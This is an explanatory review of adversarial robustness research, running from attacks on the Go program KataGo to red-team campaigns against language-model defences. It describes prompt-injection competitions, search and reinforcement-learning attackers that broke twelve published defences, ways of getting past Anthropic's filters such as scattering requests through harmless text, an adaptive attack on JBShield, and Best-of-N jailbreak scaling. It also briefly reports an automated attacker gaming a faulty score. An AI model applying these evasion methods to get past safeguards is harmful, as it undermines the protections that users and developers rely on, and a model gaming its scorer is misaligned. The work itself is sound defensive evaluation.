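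The separately trained attacker is a cleaner test because it never played the intermediate defenders. It started from an early version of the original attacker that predated the ring attack, and learned its own variant of that attack. Against a defender examining 256 positions per move, it won 60% of games after 500 days of processor time. The original attacker had taken longer to learn to beat the unhardened KataGo, so at that level of search, nine rounds of hardening had not made KataGo harder to learn to beat. The hardening did help when the defender searched more. At 4,096 positions, the separately trained attacker won only 4% of its games, while the ninth-round attacker, which had used about five times as much compute, won 59%.

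The hardened network was only partially protected, and it had become a weaker ordinary player, losing 66% of its games against the original KataGo at equal search. Finding attacks took 18 times as much compute as learning to resist them. Tseng and colleagues are somewhat encouraged by how little compute the defence needed in comparison, because a defender might become safe by training on enough attacks if someone could find new ones much faster. So far, each new attack has been different enough to beat a defender trained on the previous ones.

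The variants hardly differ to a human player. The shape of the ring or the position of the small group inside it changes, but the defence is always to capture the small group before the opponent captures the ring. An amateur who understands this can defend against every variant, whereas the networks seem to have learned each one separately.

The third defence changed the network's design. KataGo's network is convolutional, so it builds up its view of the board from small neighbourhoods, and its developer suspected that this made it misjudge large rings. Tseng and colleagues trained a new Go program around a transformer, a design that can relate distant points directly. It reached roughly the level of top professionals, but a retrained ring attack beat it in 78% of games. Most of the compute behind the 467% in the table went into the original attack on KataGo, and the retraining took less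 compute than the transformer's own training. The original attacker, which had never played a transformer, won 2.5% of games at a lower level of search. Tseng and colleagues also cite another team's network that mixes the two designs, which did better than a convolutional one on a set of ring positions but still failed on some. They now suspect that self-play itself is the cause, because a program that plays only against itself is unlikely to discover blind spots that its opponent shares.

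### Does a larger cast of opponents help?

Self-play can settle into a local equilibrium, where neither player gains from a small change of strategy even though a very different strategy would win. One remedy is to train the defender against many opponents at once. In *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training*, Czempin and Gleave (2022) tried this in two small games, then froze the defenders and trained new attackers against them.

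In Laser Tag, where two players move around a grid and score by hitting each other with a beam, an attacker overtook a defender trained by ordinary self-play after, on average, less than 60% as many training steps as the defender had taken. Training the defender with 80 opponents almost doubled the number of steps the attacker needed, but it took 81 times the compute because each opponent had to train as long as the defender did. In Simple Push, a simpler game about reaching a hidden target, two opponents gave as much protection as sixteen. Czempin and Gleave suggest that the number of opponents needed may depend on how many broadly different strategies a game allows, not on how large the game is.

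The Laser Tag result also depends on when the tester stops training the attackers. With continued training, attackers beat the population-trained defenders on average, but their results against ordinary self-play defenders got worse again. A tester who looked only at the end of training would conclude that population training had weakened the defenders. A more likely explanation is that training an attacker against the ordinary defenders was unstable.

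Ding (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, a Princeton thesis, ran a larger test in the video game Street Fighter. Two of the methods compared came from earlier work on large games. League training, developed for StarCraft, keeps a pool of players, some of which train only to expose weaknesses in the main ones. Policy-space response oracles (PSRO) also keeps every saved player, computes the equilibrium mixture among them and trains a new player against it. Ding froze the highest-rated player from each method and trained a new attacker against it until the attacker stopped improving. The two figures in each cell are for playing on the left and right of the screen.

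| How the defender trained | Best rating | New attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Against the game's built-in opponent only | – | 99% / 99% |
| Against the current version of one opponent | 1082 / 1164 | 96% / 91% |
| Against all earlier versions equally | 1079 / 1150 | 100% / 95% |
| PSRO | 1262 / 1517 | 97% / 88% |
| League | 1682 / 1503 | 94% / 94% |

On the left side, the league player is rated 600 points above the one-opponent player, which in the Elo system used in chess means an expected win rate of about 97%. Yet a new attacker beats the league player 94% of the time and the one-opponent player 96% of the time, and the margins of error overlap. League training made the player much stronger against the opponents in the pool but barely harder to exploit. People could also beat these players fairly consistently by guarding and timing low kicks.

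The test has two weaknesses. First, most of the players tested lost to the game's own scripted opponents. Second, testing a single player from each pool is somewhat unfair to PSRO, because the theory behind it concerns the whole mixture. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who always plays rock loses every round to an opponent who knows it, but a player who chooses among the three at random cannot be exploited. A fairer test would draw a different player from the mixture for each match, and the attacker might then win less often.

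### A proof that training converges

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *PATROL*, present what they call the first provable defence against attackers of this kind in two-player games. They argue that alternating rounds of attack and defence are not guaranteed to converge, even in simple games. PATROL instead uses a training method designed to move towards the equilibrium, and they prove that it converges there asymptotically, meaning in the limit of endless training.

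A player at the equilibrium is guaranteed an average result no worse than the value of the game, whatever strategy the opponent adopts. In an evenly matched game, that means at least breaking even. The guarantee holds even if the opponent knows the player's strategy or uses one the player has never faced, so it is far stronger than a good record against any list of attackers.

PATROL's convergence guarantee applies only in the limit, but developers release a network after a finite number of steps. A method could leave its players almost completely exploitable for the first billion steps and still converge later. Convergence alone therefore does not bound how exploitable a particular network is, so PATROL does not certify the network that a developer deploys. To estimate that network's exploitability, the developer would still have to train a new attacker against it, which gives only a lower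 bound.

The proof also concerns two-player zero-sum games in which the attacker acts only through its own moves. Guo and colleagues exclude attackers who tamper with the game or the defender's network. For a language model, the corresponding game would have to include every prompt and conversation an attacker might try, and a judge that never makes mistakes.

### From Go to language models

Tseng and colleagues chose Go because it ought to be an easy case. The programs play far better than people, the attacker has only a few hundred legal moves each turn, and the rules make clear who has won. The programs also had a known weakness that is simple enough to explain to a beginner. Tseng and colleagues argue that if defences fail under these conditions, robustness will probably be even harder to achieve in open-ended settings.

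An experiment by Czempin and Gleave supports the point about the number of moves. In the original version of Simple Push, new attackers found no way to exploit the defender. They then let each player send the other one of 50 signals that had no effect on the game and that a sensible player would ignore. Attackers learned to beat the defender using these signals, but not when there were fewer than 25 of them. Text gives an attacker far more than 50 ways to distract a model.

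One reason to expect language models to do better than KataGo is that they can always refuse, while a Go player has no move that guarantees at least a draw. The equilibrium theorem relies on this option to refuse, which lets the defender always stay safe by giving up some usefulness. An agent that reads untrusted documents gives up more, since it can't refuse to read them and still do its job.

Attackers of a hosted model also face tighter limits than the Go attackers, who could run KataGo's network on any position they liked. The separately trained attacker used about 1,400 days of processor time. A company can limit queries, close accounts and retrain its model once an attack becomes known. Tseng and colleagues suggest defences that adapt while an attacker is still learning. These measures don't protect a model whose weights are public, because an attacker can practise on a private copy.

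KataGo also differs from language models in that it learned only from its own games, which may have given it little reason to learn about large rings. A language model is first trained on an enormous amount of human writing, including many descriptions of deception and fraud, so self-play is plausibly less likely to leave it ignorant of a trick that any amateur knows. But Nasr and colleagues easily broke language-model defences, which suggests that a model familiar with a trick can still be vulnerable to it.

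The win rates from Go are therefore a poor guide to how often a jailbreak will succeed. The gap between old and new attackers is more worrying, because it did not arise from anything specific to Go. Developers of language models can run the same check by freezing the finished defender, training a new attacker from a different starting point, and publishing its success rate and the resources it used. Self-RedTeam's models took only a few hours to train, so an outside group could repeat the test many times. To test a closed model such as GPT-5.6, the group would need the developer's permission to make that many queries.

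## What have red teams found when they attacked published defences?

A red team takes a finished defence and tries to break it, much as the new attackers in Go did with the hardened versions of KataGo. Red teams that made a serious effort broke most of the published language-model defences described below. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers held up much better, but they cover a narrow subject, and Anthropic set its attackers a harder goal than most testers do.

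### How a campaign is run

The organisers of a campaign decide which systems and harms are in scope, what access the attackers get and how much to tell them about the defence. They also decide what feedback to give after each attempt, how much effort to allow, what to pay and how to grade the results.

Three large campaigns differed widely in design. Nasr and colleagues ran a public competition alongside their automated attacks. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes the competition whose scenarios OpenAI later reused to test GPT-Red. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reports on a bounty programme in which Anthropic paid outsiders to attack its filters.

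| | Nasr and colleagues | Dziemian and colleagues | Sharma and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under attack | Ten models and five defences | 13 models | One model guarded by filters |
| Attackers | Over 500 entrants | 464 entrants | 405 people invited |
| Task | Make an agent carry out a planted instruction | The same, while hiding it from the user | Get detailed answers to ten questions about weapons |
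| Prizes | $20,000 in total | $40,000 in total | Up to $15,000 for a jailbreak |
| Grading | A program, with human judges for appeals | A program and a language model | A language model with a checklist for each question |

Nasr and colleagues hid the models' names and didn't tell entrants that a defence might be present, although entrants could watch the agent's reasoning and actions live. But the researchers advise companies to give human testers full details of the defence. Dziemian and colleagues told entrants more than a real attacker would usually know, including the conversation so far and the exact action to trigger.

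Prizes also affect what attackers look for. Nasr and colleagues paid $200 for the shortest successful injection in each challenge, so entrants had a reason to keep shortening attacks that already worked. Sharma and colleagues tied payment to the number of questions answered, which rewarded general methods over attacks that worked on only one question.

### People, search programs and trained attackers

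Nasr and colleagues describe every attack as the same loop. The attacker proposes an input, scores the result and uses the best attempts to write the next ones. In their search attack, one language model rewrites earlier attempts and another scores the results from 1 to 10. The attack may query the defended system up to 800 times per scenario, and the attacking model's weights never change.

Nasr and colleagues' reinforcement-learning attacker updates its weights, as GPT-Red did in training. It gets five tries per session, receives the reply and a score after each, and runs 32 sessions for every test case. The team found gradient methods such as GCG unreliable on text and used GCG against only one defence.

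Human attackers can reframe a task in ways that nobody programmed, but they vary widely in skill and make far fewer attempts than automated attacks. They also need no special access. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) reviewed published jailbreak methods in *SoK* and found that most require only the ability to send prompts and read replies.

Automated attackers are more likely to exploit a faulty score. Against the StruQ defence, the reinforcement-learning attacker earned a high score by repeating a phrase many times, which made the model more likely to echo it. That score was weak evidence about the defence's robustness.

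### Twelve published defences

Nasr and colleagues attacked twelve defences of four kinds, choosing for each the method they thought most likely to work. The table gives the highest success rate they report in their main account of each defence.

| Kind | Defence | What it does | Attack | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Spotlighting | Marks the trusted text | Search | Above 95% |
| | Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Search | Above 95% |
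| | RPO | Adds an instruction tuned against known jailbreaks | Reinforcement learning | 98% |
| Training | Circuit Breakers | Trains the model against jailbreaks | Reinforcement learning | 100% |
| | StruQ | Trains the model against injections | Reinforcement learning | 100% |
| | MetaSecAlign | Does the same for agents | Search | 96% |
| Filtering | Protect AI | Screens text with a small classifier | Search | 90% |
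| | PromptGuard | Screens text with a small classifier | Search | 94% |
| | Model Armor | Screens text with a proprietary filter | Search | 90% |
| | PIGuard | Screens text with a small classifier | Search | 71% |
| Secret check | Data Sentinel | Tests whether the text stops a model from repeating a secret key | Reinforcement learning | Every case |
| | MELON | Reruns the agent without the user's request and looks for the same actions | Search | 95% |

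The contrast with earlier tests is clearest for MetaSecAlign, a retrained version of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. Its developers reported an ASR of 2% on a static set of known attacks, but the search attack reached 96%. Nasr and colleagues also compared MetaSecAlign with the original Llama model. In their own tests, the retraining cut the static ASR from 35% to 5% but the search ASR only from 100% to 96%.

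The MELON test also gives some idea of how much knowing the defence helps an attacker. Against MELON on Llama 3.3 70B, the search attack succeeded 76% of the time without that knowledge and 95% of the time when Nasr and colleagues gave the attacker full details of the method. Most of the attack's success therefore came from persistent search without inside information.

On GPT-5 Mini, the static attacks never succeeded even with no defence in place, while search succeeded 75% of the time. A developer who ran only the static attacks would therefore see a perfect score even for a defence that did nothing.

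PIGuard lowered the search ASR from 100% to 71% on Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 75% to 49% on GPT-5 Mini, but the share of ordinary tasks that the Gemini agent completed also fell, from 74% to 39%. Nasr and colleagues doubt that the protection would last if someone tuned the filter to produce an acceptable number of false alarms.

They conclude that the prompting defences made no difference to robustness, but their figures for GPT-5 Mini don't quite fit that. With spotlighting, the search ASR fell from 75% to 47% and the agent completed slightly more ordinary tasks. Each figure comes from a single search per scenario, and results vary a lot between runs, so the gain needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

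The percentages in the table can't be used to rank the defences, because the tests used different benchmarks and underlying models, following each defence's original evaluation where possible. The attackers also had ample computing power, so the rates don't show how much is needed to break each defence.

Nasr and colleagues left out one family of defences. In a "plan-then-execute" system, the agent fixes its list of actions before it reads any untrusted text, so in most of the chosen scenarios a planted instruction could not add an action. They object that this design suits only some tasks and makes agents less useful. They may be right, but because they left it out, the twelve defences they broke don't show that every kind of defence breaks.

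### People against the search program

The human competition and the search attack shared 29 scenarios. The search attack succeeded in 69% of them, while in each scenario at least one human entrant succeeded. Entrants as a group also needed fewer queries.

This comparison favours the humans, because up to several hundred people worked on each scenario, while the program attempted it once. Comparing the program with individual people is fairer. Of the three people who tried all 29 scenarios, the best succeeded in 75%, about two scenarios more than the program, and the other two did worse than the program. GPT-Red later beat human entrants by a wide margin on another set of scenarios, so the best automated attackers may already outperform humans.

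Success rates per human submission are harder to interpret. In a challenge built around Spotlighting, four of the six models failed more often with the defence than without it. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the attack success rate rose from 28.8% to 43.7%. Spotlighting probably didn't weaken the models, because different people may have attempted the two versions, and anyone who had beaten one could try the same idea on the other.

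### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic built these filters to stop its models from helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A written "constitution" lists permitted and forbidden kinds of content. A language model uses the list to generate training examples, and developers train two classifiers on them. One checks the user's prompt, and the other checks the model's reply as it is generated and can stop it before it finishes.

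Sharma and colleagues focus on universal jailbreaks, which are methods that get detailed answers to the great majority of questions in a field. They argue that someone without expertise would need reliable help with many steps, so a jailbreak that works only occasionally is much less dangerous.

The people Anthropic invited spent an estimated 4,720 hours on the attack (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417). None of them got answers to all ten questions with even half the detail an unguarded model would give. When the graders required about the same detail as an unguarded model, nobody got more than six of the ten answers. One reported attack seemed to succeed, but it exploited a software error that let some text through after the filter had flagged it.

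That prototype refused far too many harmless requests for general use. Anthropic then trained a second version, which raised the refusal rate on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the compute needed to run the model by 23.7%. In automated tests, the model refused more than 95% of jailbreak attempts with these filters, compared with 14% without them. The thousands of hours of human red-teaming were spent on the prototype, not on this second version.

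Later red-teaming did find universal jailbreaks. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports further bounty programmes, with rewards of up to $35,000, against a newer version of the two-filter design and three successors. Attackers had learned to scatter a forbidden request through harmless text, or to get the model to reply in terms that looked innocent unless read with the question. The successors therefore judge the prompt and reply together. The last two also screen all traffic with a classifier that uses little compute and send only suspicious exchanges to a stronger one.

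In the table, a serious break is a jailbreak that got answers to more than five of eight questions, with each answer at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's.

| System | Queries by attackers | Serious breaks | Breaks answering all eight | Refusals on real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate filters for prompt and reply | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 0.073% |
| One filter for both together | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 0.038% |
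| Two-stage version | 569,000 | 5 | None | 0.036% |
| Final version | 198,000 | 1 | None | 0.050% |

Red teams attacked the final version for about 1,736 hours. It refuses one exchange in 2,000, and some of those refusals are correct, so the rate of false refusals is lower. It also adds far less computation than the original design.

The evidence that it is more robust than its predecessors is weaker. At the two-stage version's rate, 198,000 queries would produce 1.7 serious breaks on average, so finding one is no sign of improvement. At the rate for separate filters, the average would be 3.7, and red teamers would still find one or none about 12% of the time by chance. Anthropic also replaced half the questions and changed the rewards between campaigns, which makes their results harder to compare.

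Bounty participants found no universal jailbreaks for the two-stage version, but Cunningham and colleagues say in a footnote that experts outside the programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools. They thank the UK AI Security Institute, its US counterpart and the research group FAR.AI for testing various versions, but don't say who found those jailbreaks or how long it took.

The better record of these filters is consistent with what Nasr and colleagues found, because the tests differed. Nasr and colleagues counted one harmful action in a scenario as a success, and their search program had access to the filter's confidence. Anthropic's attackers had to find one method that worked across most of a subject. They extracted some harmful information, which would count as a failure of the defence under a stricter criterion.

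### Attacks that carry over between models

Dziemian and colleagues describe a competition that tested models mostly as their developers had trained them, with no outside filter. Attacks succeeded least often against Claude Opus 4.5, in 0.5% of attempts, but entrants still made it fail in 13 of 37 scenarios. They succeeded most often against Gemini 2.5 Pro, in 8.5% of attempts, and it failed in all 37. For every model, the number of successes grew roughly in proportion to the number of attempts, with no sign that entrants were running out of ideas.

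The red-teaming also included MetaSecAlign, which provides an independent check on a defence that Nasr and colleagues had broken. Although MetaSecAlign was specially trained to resist prompt injections, Dziemian and colleagues group it with the other open-weight models, which were generally less robust than the Claude and GPT models.

They then ran 2,679 attacks that had already succeeded against all the models. The attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 worked 44% to 81% of the time on each of the other models. None of the attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Opus. If a developer collects attacks on a weak model and they fail against a strong one, that is therefore little evidence that the strong model is robust.

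A few skilled entrants had a large effect. One wrote 63 slightly different versions of a single template, which together succeeded in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. The attack success rates are averages over entrants of very mixed ability, so a better attacker with the same information could exceed them. Dziemian and colleagues therefore claim too much when they call the rates an upper limit on how vulnerable the models are to single-turn attacks because entrants had unusually good information.

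These rates also describe models from 2025. The organisers planned to repeat the competition with new scenarios and newer models. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on a model from the developer Reflection, lists six rounds up to August 2026 and describes a three-week public bounty for injections that work on agents as companies deploy them.

### JBShield, broken and rebuilt

JBShield looks for jailbreaks in a model's internal activations. It computes one score for harmful content and another for signs of a jailbreak, and flags a prompt only if both exceed their thresholds. Its developers reported an attack success rate of 0% on Llama 3 8B, even against an attack adapted to the defence.

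In *Revisiting JBShield* (2026), Derya and Sunar built a stronger adaptive attack with full access to the model and the defence. They first weakened only the activations linked to refusal, and JBShield caught nearly every attempt. They then lowered only the score for harmful content, and 50% of the resulting prompts both escaped detection and drew a harmful reply. Combining the two methods raised this to 53.4%. The jailbreak score could stay high because an attacker needs to push only one of the two scores below its threshold.

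The combined attack improves on the simpler one by less than those percentages suggest. Derya and Sunar's success rates exclude requests for which an attack produced no usable prompt. Each attack started with 100 harmful requests, and the simpler one succeeded with 47 of 94 usable prompts and the combined one with 47 of 88, so each broke the defence on 47 requests. Both rates are far above 0%. The combined attack succeeded 30.7% of the time even when JBShield also adjusted the model's activations to steer it towards a safe reply.

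Derya and Sunar then designed a replacement, Representation Trajectory Verification (RTV). It measures how closely the activations match the refusal pattern at three layers of the network for each of the last five tokens, giving 15 numbers. It flags a prompt if these numbers are unlike those of both ordinary harmless prompts and plainly worded harmful ones. RTV caught all 164 prompts from the earlier attack. Derya and Sunar next attacked RTV with full knowledge of its design, and their best attack had an ASR of 7% and took 13 times as many steps.

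RTV's threshold lets it flag one legitimate prompt in 20, which would be far too many for a public chatbot. With a limit of one in 100, it caught 81% of the original attack prompts. It also caught only 58% of the fluent prompts written by PAIR, compared with 77% for JBShield. An attacker could therefore start with PAIR instead of the slow attack that gave the 7% figure. All the tests used one model, and RTV's designers carried out the attacks on it.

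### What a partial defence is worth

A defence that an attacker can break may still be worth having if it makes attacks take more attempts. When the search program beat the Gemini agent, its first success typically took 13 queries with no defence and 46 with PIGuard. MetaSecAlign's training raised the figure from 14 to 37 for Llama. The difference matters little to an automated attacker, but each extra failure gives a company another chance to spot the attack. Nasr and colleagues accept that filters are useful against unsophisticated attackers, as one part of a larger defence.

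Getting past a filter can also make the model less useful to the attacker. Cunningham and colleagues measured this with two jailbreaks that scramble the request and the reply. Claude Opus 4 normally answered 74.2% of a set of graduate-level science questions correctly, but only 32.3% under one jailbreak and 49% under the other. They warn that the difference between the two jailbreaks suggests attackers could find methods that reduce the model's accuracy less.

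A defence that adds work for attackers protects best when every attacker has to do that work. The four universal jailbreaks for Anthropic's separate filters took an average of 27 hours each to find, by the attackers' own account, but someone who is given a working one needs almost no time. The hours needed to find an attack are therefore a poor measure of security once it has leaked, unless the developer can detect and block it faster than it spreads.

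## How much does a failed attack prove?

Suppose a tester makes 300 attempts against a defence and none succeeds. If the attempts are independent and each has the same chance $p$ of success, the probability that all 300 fail is $(1-p)^{300}$, which is 5% when $p$ is about 1%. The tester can therefore say, with 95% confidence, that the ASR is at most about 1% per attempt. In general, zero successes in $n$ attempts gives an upper limit of roughly $3/n$ at this confidence level, so lowering the limit to 0.1% takes about 3,000 attempts without a success.

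A limit of 1% per attempt still leaves room for a weak defence. If the true rate is 1%, the chance that 100 independent attempts succeed at least once is

$$1-(1-0.01)^{100} \approx 63\%.$$

Both calculations require attempts that differ from one another. If a model always gives the same reply to the same prompt, sending that prompt 300 times amounts to one attempt. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) recommends checking for this by counting the distinct replies to each request and dividing by the number of attempts. A ratio near 1 means hardly any replies were repeats.

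### Attackers outside the sample

The 1% limit applies only to attempts drawn in the same way as the 300 that failed. If an attacker learns from each failure, their chance of success changes during the attack. In *Jailbreaking for the Average Jane* (2026), attackers had only the ten weakest methods from a larger collection. Choosing among them at random gave an attack success rate of about 20%, while algorithms that learned which methods worked reached about 50%.

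An attacker can also use a method that the tester never tried. For example, Nasr and colleagues' search attack beat GPT-5 Mini after static attacks had failed. Thousands more static attempts would have given a tighter upper bound on the success rate of static attacks, but no information about how often search would succeed.

The same statistics can cover an adaptive attacker if the tester counts whole campaigns instead of single attempts. If ten independent campaigns of the same kind all fail, the upper limit on the chance that another would succeed is 26%. After only one failed campaign, the limit is 95%, no matter how many queries it used. Randomised smoothing, a way of certifying large networks, also relies on confidence limits, but the defender generates the random draws and so knows they come from the right distribution.

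### How the success rate grows with repeated attempts

*Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack that sends randomly altered copies of a harmful request until one gets a harmful reply. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave harmful replies to 0.6% of 159 requests when each was sent once in plain wording, to 41% within 100 altered attempts per request, and to 78% within 10,000.

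Across many models, the results roughly followed a power law,

$$-\log(\text{ASR}) = aN^{-b},$$

where $N$ is the number of attempts per request and $a$ and $b$ are constants fitted to each model. Using only the first 1,000 attempts, Hughes and colleagues predicted the ASR at 10,000 with an average error of 4.4 percentage points for text. Their forecasts were consistently too low for the models that turned out to be easiest to break.

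The power law is puzzling because the chance that all $N$ attempts on a single request fail is $(1-p)^N$, which shrinks exponentially. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, traced it to differences between requests. Easy requests break early, and the hard ones that remain slow the fall in the average failure rate. Each row of the following invented example has 100 requests and an average success rate of 1% per attempt.

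| Chance of success per attempt | Requests broken within 100 attempts each | Within 1,000 attempts each |
|---|---|---|
| 1% for every request | 63% | Almost 100% |
| 9.1% for ten requests, 0.1% for the other ninety | 19% | 67% |
| 100% for one request, 0% for the rest | 1% | 1% |

Testers can't distinguish these defences by trying each request once. To predict how well a defence will withstand repeated attacks, they have to make many attempts at each request.

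Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, turned this explanation into a forecasting method. They make $n$ attempts at each request, fit a standard curve (a Beta distribution) to the spread of success rates, and take from it a number $\alpha$ that describes the tail of hard requests. The forecast for a larger number of attempts $N$ is

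$$\text{ASR}_N = 1-(1-\text{ASR}_n)\left(\frac{n}{N}\right)^{\alpha}.$$

If 100 attempts on each request break 80% of requests and $\alpha$ is 0.4, the unbroken share should fall from 20% to about 8% at 1,000 attempts. In tests on two models, forecasts from 100 attempts missed the attack success rate at 1,000 by 1.66 percentage points on average. A simpler method missed by 12.04 points because it treated any request still unbroken after 100 attempts as unbreakable.

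Rankings can also change with the number of attempts. Against GPT-4.1-mini, random alterations did worse than a trained attacker on the first attempt but overtook it by the fifteenth. Feng and colleagues stress that their fitted numbers describe one combination of requests, attacker, model and judge, so a tester who changes any of these must refit the curve.

Later work has cast doubt on the power law. Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, found that strong attacks on weaker models succeed much faster than a power law predicts, with the share of unbroken requests shrinking exponentially. They attribute this to the attack's strength, which gives even the safest requests a real chance of being broken. Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, argues that the exponential phase can come from using a small set of requests. Once an attack has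 broken all the easier ones, the remaining failed attempts come from the hardest request, and the chance that repeated attempts on one request all fail shrinks exponentially. When he used larger subsets of his 400 requests, the exponential phase began later, as his explanation predicts.

Even before that phase, Biroli found that the exponent wasn't fixed. It rose from 0.1 at two attempts to above 2 at several hundred. He fitted his own formula to results from 100 altered versions of each request, with 300 replies to each version. He then used it to predict the share of requests still unbroken after up to 10,000 versions, with one reply to each. Its predictions were accurate to within a factor of about 1.2, compared with 1.7 and 1.9 for Feng and colleagues' method on the two models. But these were small models, and most of his attacks added noise to a model's internal representation of the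 prompt, which users of a hosted model can't do. Forecasts over a tenfold increase in attempts therefore have reasonable support, but longer ones depend heavily on which formula is used.

### Forecasting failures too rare to observe

A company may test a model on a thousand queries and then deploy it to answer billions. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to predict failures at the larger scale from tests in which none occurred. A model may refuse two queries when tested, yet have a one-in-a-billion chance of giving a harmful reply to one and a one-in-fifty chance for the other. Jones and colleagues measure these probabilities and track how the largest grows as they add queries.

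Suppose the riskiest of 100 queries has a $10^{-8}$ chance of producing harmful output, and the riskiest of 1,000 has a $10^{-4}$ chance. The exponent has halved with a tenfold increase in queries. If the pattern continues, the riskiest of 10,000 queries will have a $10^{-2}$ chance and the riskiest of 100,000 a $10^{-1}$ chance. In general, for a riskiest query with probability $p$ among $n$ queries, the method assumes that

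$$\log n = c + k\big[-\log(-\log p)\big]$$

and fits the constants $c$ and $k$ to the ten riskiest test queries. Extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics concerned with maxima, gives a reason to expect this straight line for many distributions, though not for all.

Jones and colleagues tested the forecasts on queries they generated about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 queries for each. They made forecasts from small samples and compared them with the riskiest query in much larger samples. Forecasts that used 900 queries to predict the highest probability among 90,000 were within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all the sample sizes they tried, forecasts were that close 72% of the time. The method underestimated the probability in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that extrapolated from the whole sample instead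 of its riskiest queries.

Most of these tests measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which a developer can compute in a single run of the model. A real harmful answer can take many forms, so estimating its probability requires sampling many replies to each query. In a smaller experiment that used such sampling on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the method was correct 75% of the time in predicting when the riskiest query would produce harmful instructions in more than half of the model's replies.

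The method assumes that the test queries come from the same source as those the model will receive later, and that attackers don't adapt. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that real attackers may well adapt. The assumptions are more plausible for ordinary users, whose future queries resemble their past ones. Jones and colleagues also tested forecasts over at most a thousandfold increase in queries, so extrapolating from a thousand queries to billions goes far beyond their evidence.

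### Measuring the cost of a break

A tester can also measure how much effort it takes to break a defence. This avoids having to choose an ASR that counts as a pass, and it can reveal differences that random testing misses.

Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability*, trained a classifier at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to block story continuations in which a character gets hurt. They hired people to write descriptions of injuries the classifier would miss, then trained it on the results. Some attackers had a tool that highlighted influential words and suggested replacements. The table gives the average time attackers took to find one failure.

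| Classifier | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Before adversarial training | 20 minutes | 13 minutes |
| After adversarial training | 44 minutes | 26 minutes |

Adversarial training doubled the time attackers needed to find a failure, but a tester who relied on random samples would have seen no improvement. Among 100,033 ordinary continuations, 2,447 contained injuries, and each of the four classifiers tested missed only two or three of them.

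The times also depend on who is attacking. The hired attackers mostly found borderline cases, such as an implied death in the past. Members of the research team used the same tool but had different ideas about where to look, and they found failures involving direct injuries. The 26-minute average therefore describes one group using one tool, and a more skilled group might need less time.

Computing power is easier to standardise than human time. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2024) measured how much computing power an attacker needs to reach an attack success rate of 2% as the defender uses more for adversarial training. The language models had 7.6 million to 12 billion parameters and were trained mainly for classification tasks such as detecting spam. When the attacker's computing power is plotted against the defender's on logarithmic scales,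 a slope of 1 means that the attacker must double its computing power whenever the defender does. The slope was below 1 at every model size. With a slope of 0.5, for example, an attacker would need only 41% more computing power each time the defender doubled its own.

Larger models were harder to attack for a given share of their original training compute. Extrapolating beyond the sizes they tested, Howe and colleagues suggest that defenders of sufficiently large models might eventually gain the advantage. But a defence can fail even when it takes less compute than the attack. In Go, training against attacks took far less compute than finding them, yet the retrained program still lost to new attackers.

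An estimate of the effort an attack takes is a meaningful guarantee if the attacker has to repeat that effort for every success and a success isn't worth it. Someone who wants to send a million spam messages will probably give up if each one takes 26 minutes of skilled work. A defender who can detect an attack and respond within those 26 minutes benefits even more. But tests measure only the effort that known methods require, so the guarantee lasts only until someone finds an easier method.

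Reusing an attack can greatly reduce the effort per success. Finding a universal jailbreak for Anthropic's separate filters took 27 hours on average. If a thousand people share a jailbreak that took that long to find, the search time is less than two minutes per person. Howe and colleagues computed a separate attack for each message, so their figures don't account for shared attacks.

Attacks also take less effort when they can be reused, even if they work only some of the time. Hughes and colleagues found that prompts which had worked once produced harmful replies about 20% of the time when sent again. If every such prompt has that success rate, ten tries will produce at least one harmful reply 89% of the time, even if the original search took thousands of tries. A tester should therefore measure how much effort it takes to find an attack and to reuse it on other requests and from other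 accounts.

### When the judge is wrong

If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless replies as successful attacks, 1,000 attempts against a perfect defence will produce about ten false successes. The error rate is higher when the tester counts a request as broken if any attempt at it is flagged. With 100 attempts per request and independent errors, the tester would count about 63% of requests as broken, although none were.

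False negatives have the opposite effect. If $s$ is the true success rate, $r$ the share of harmful replies that the judge catches (its recall) and $f$ the share of harmless replies that it wrongly flags, the reported rate is

$$rs + f(1-s).$$

Suppose five of 1,000 replies are harmful, and the judge has a recall of 65% and a false-positive rate of 1%. It will flag about 13 replies, of which only three are harmful, and miss the other two harmful ones. The reported attack success rate will therefore be more than twice the true rate.

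If a judge flags nothing, its only possible errors are harmful replies it missed. Zero flags in 300 attempts gives an upper limit of about 1% on the rate of flagged replies. Dividing that limit by the judge's recall, the share of harmful replies it catches, gives the limit on the rate of harmful replies. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) compared judges with human labels on 596 replies. A specially trained classifier caught 97.4% of the harmful replies, while three general language models used as judges caught between 6% and 65%. The 1% limit becomes 1.5% at 65% recall and 17% at 6% recall.

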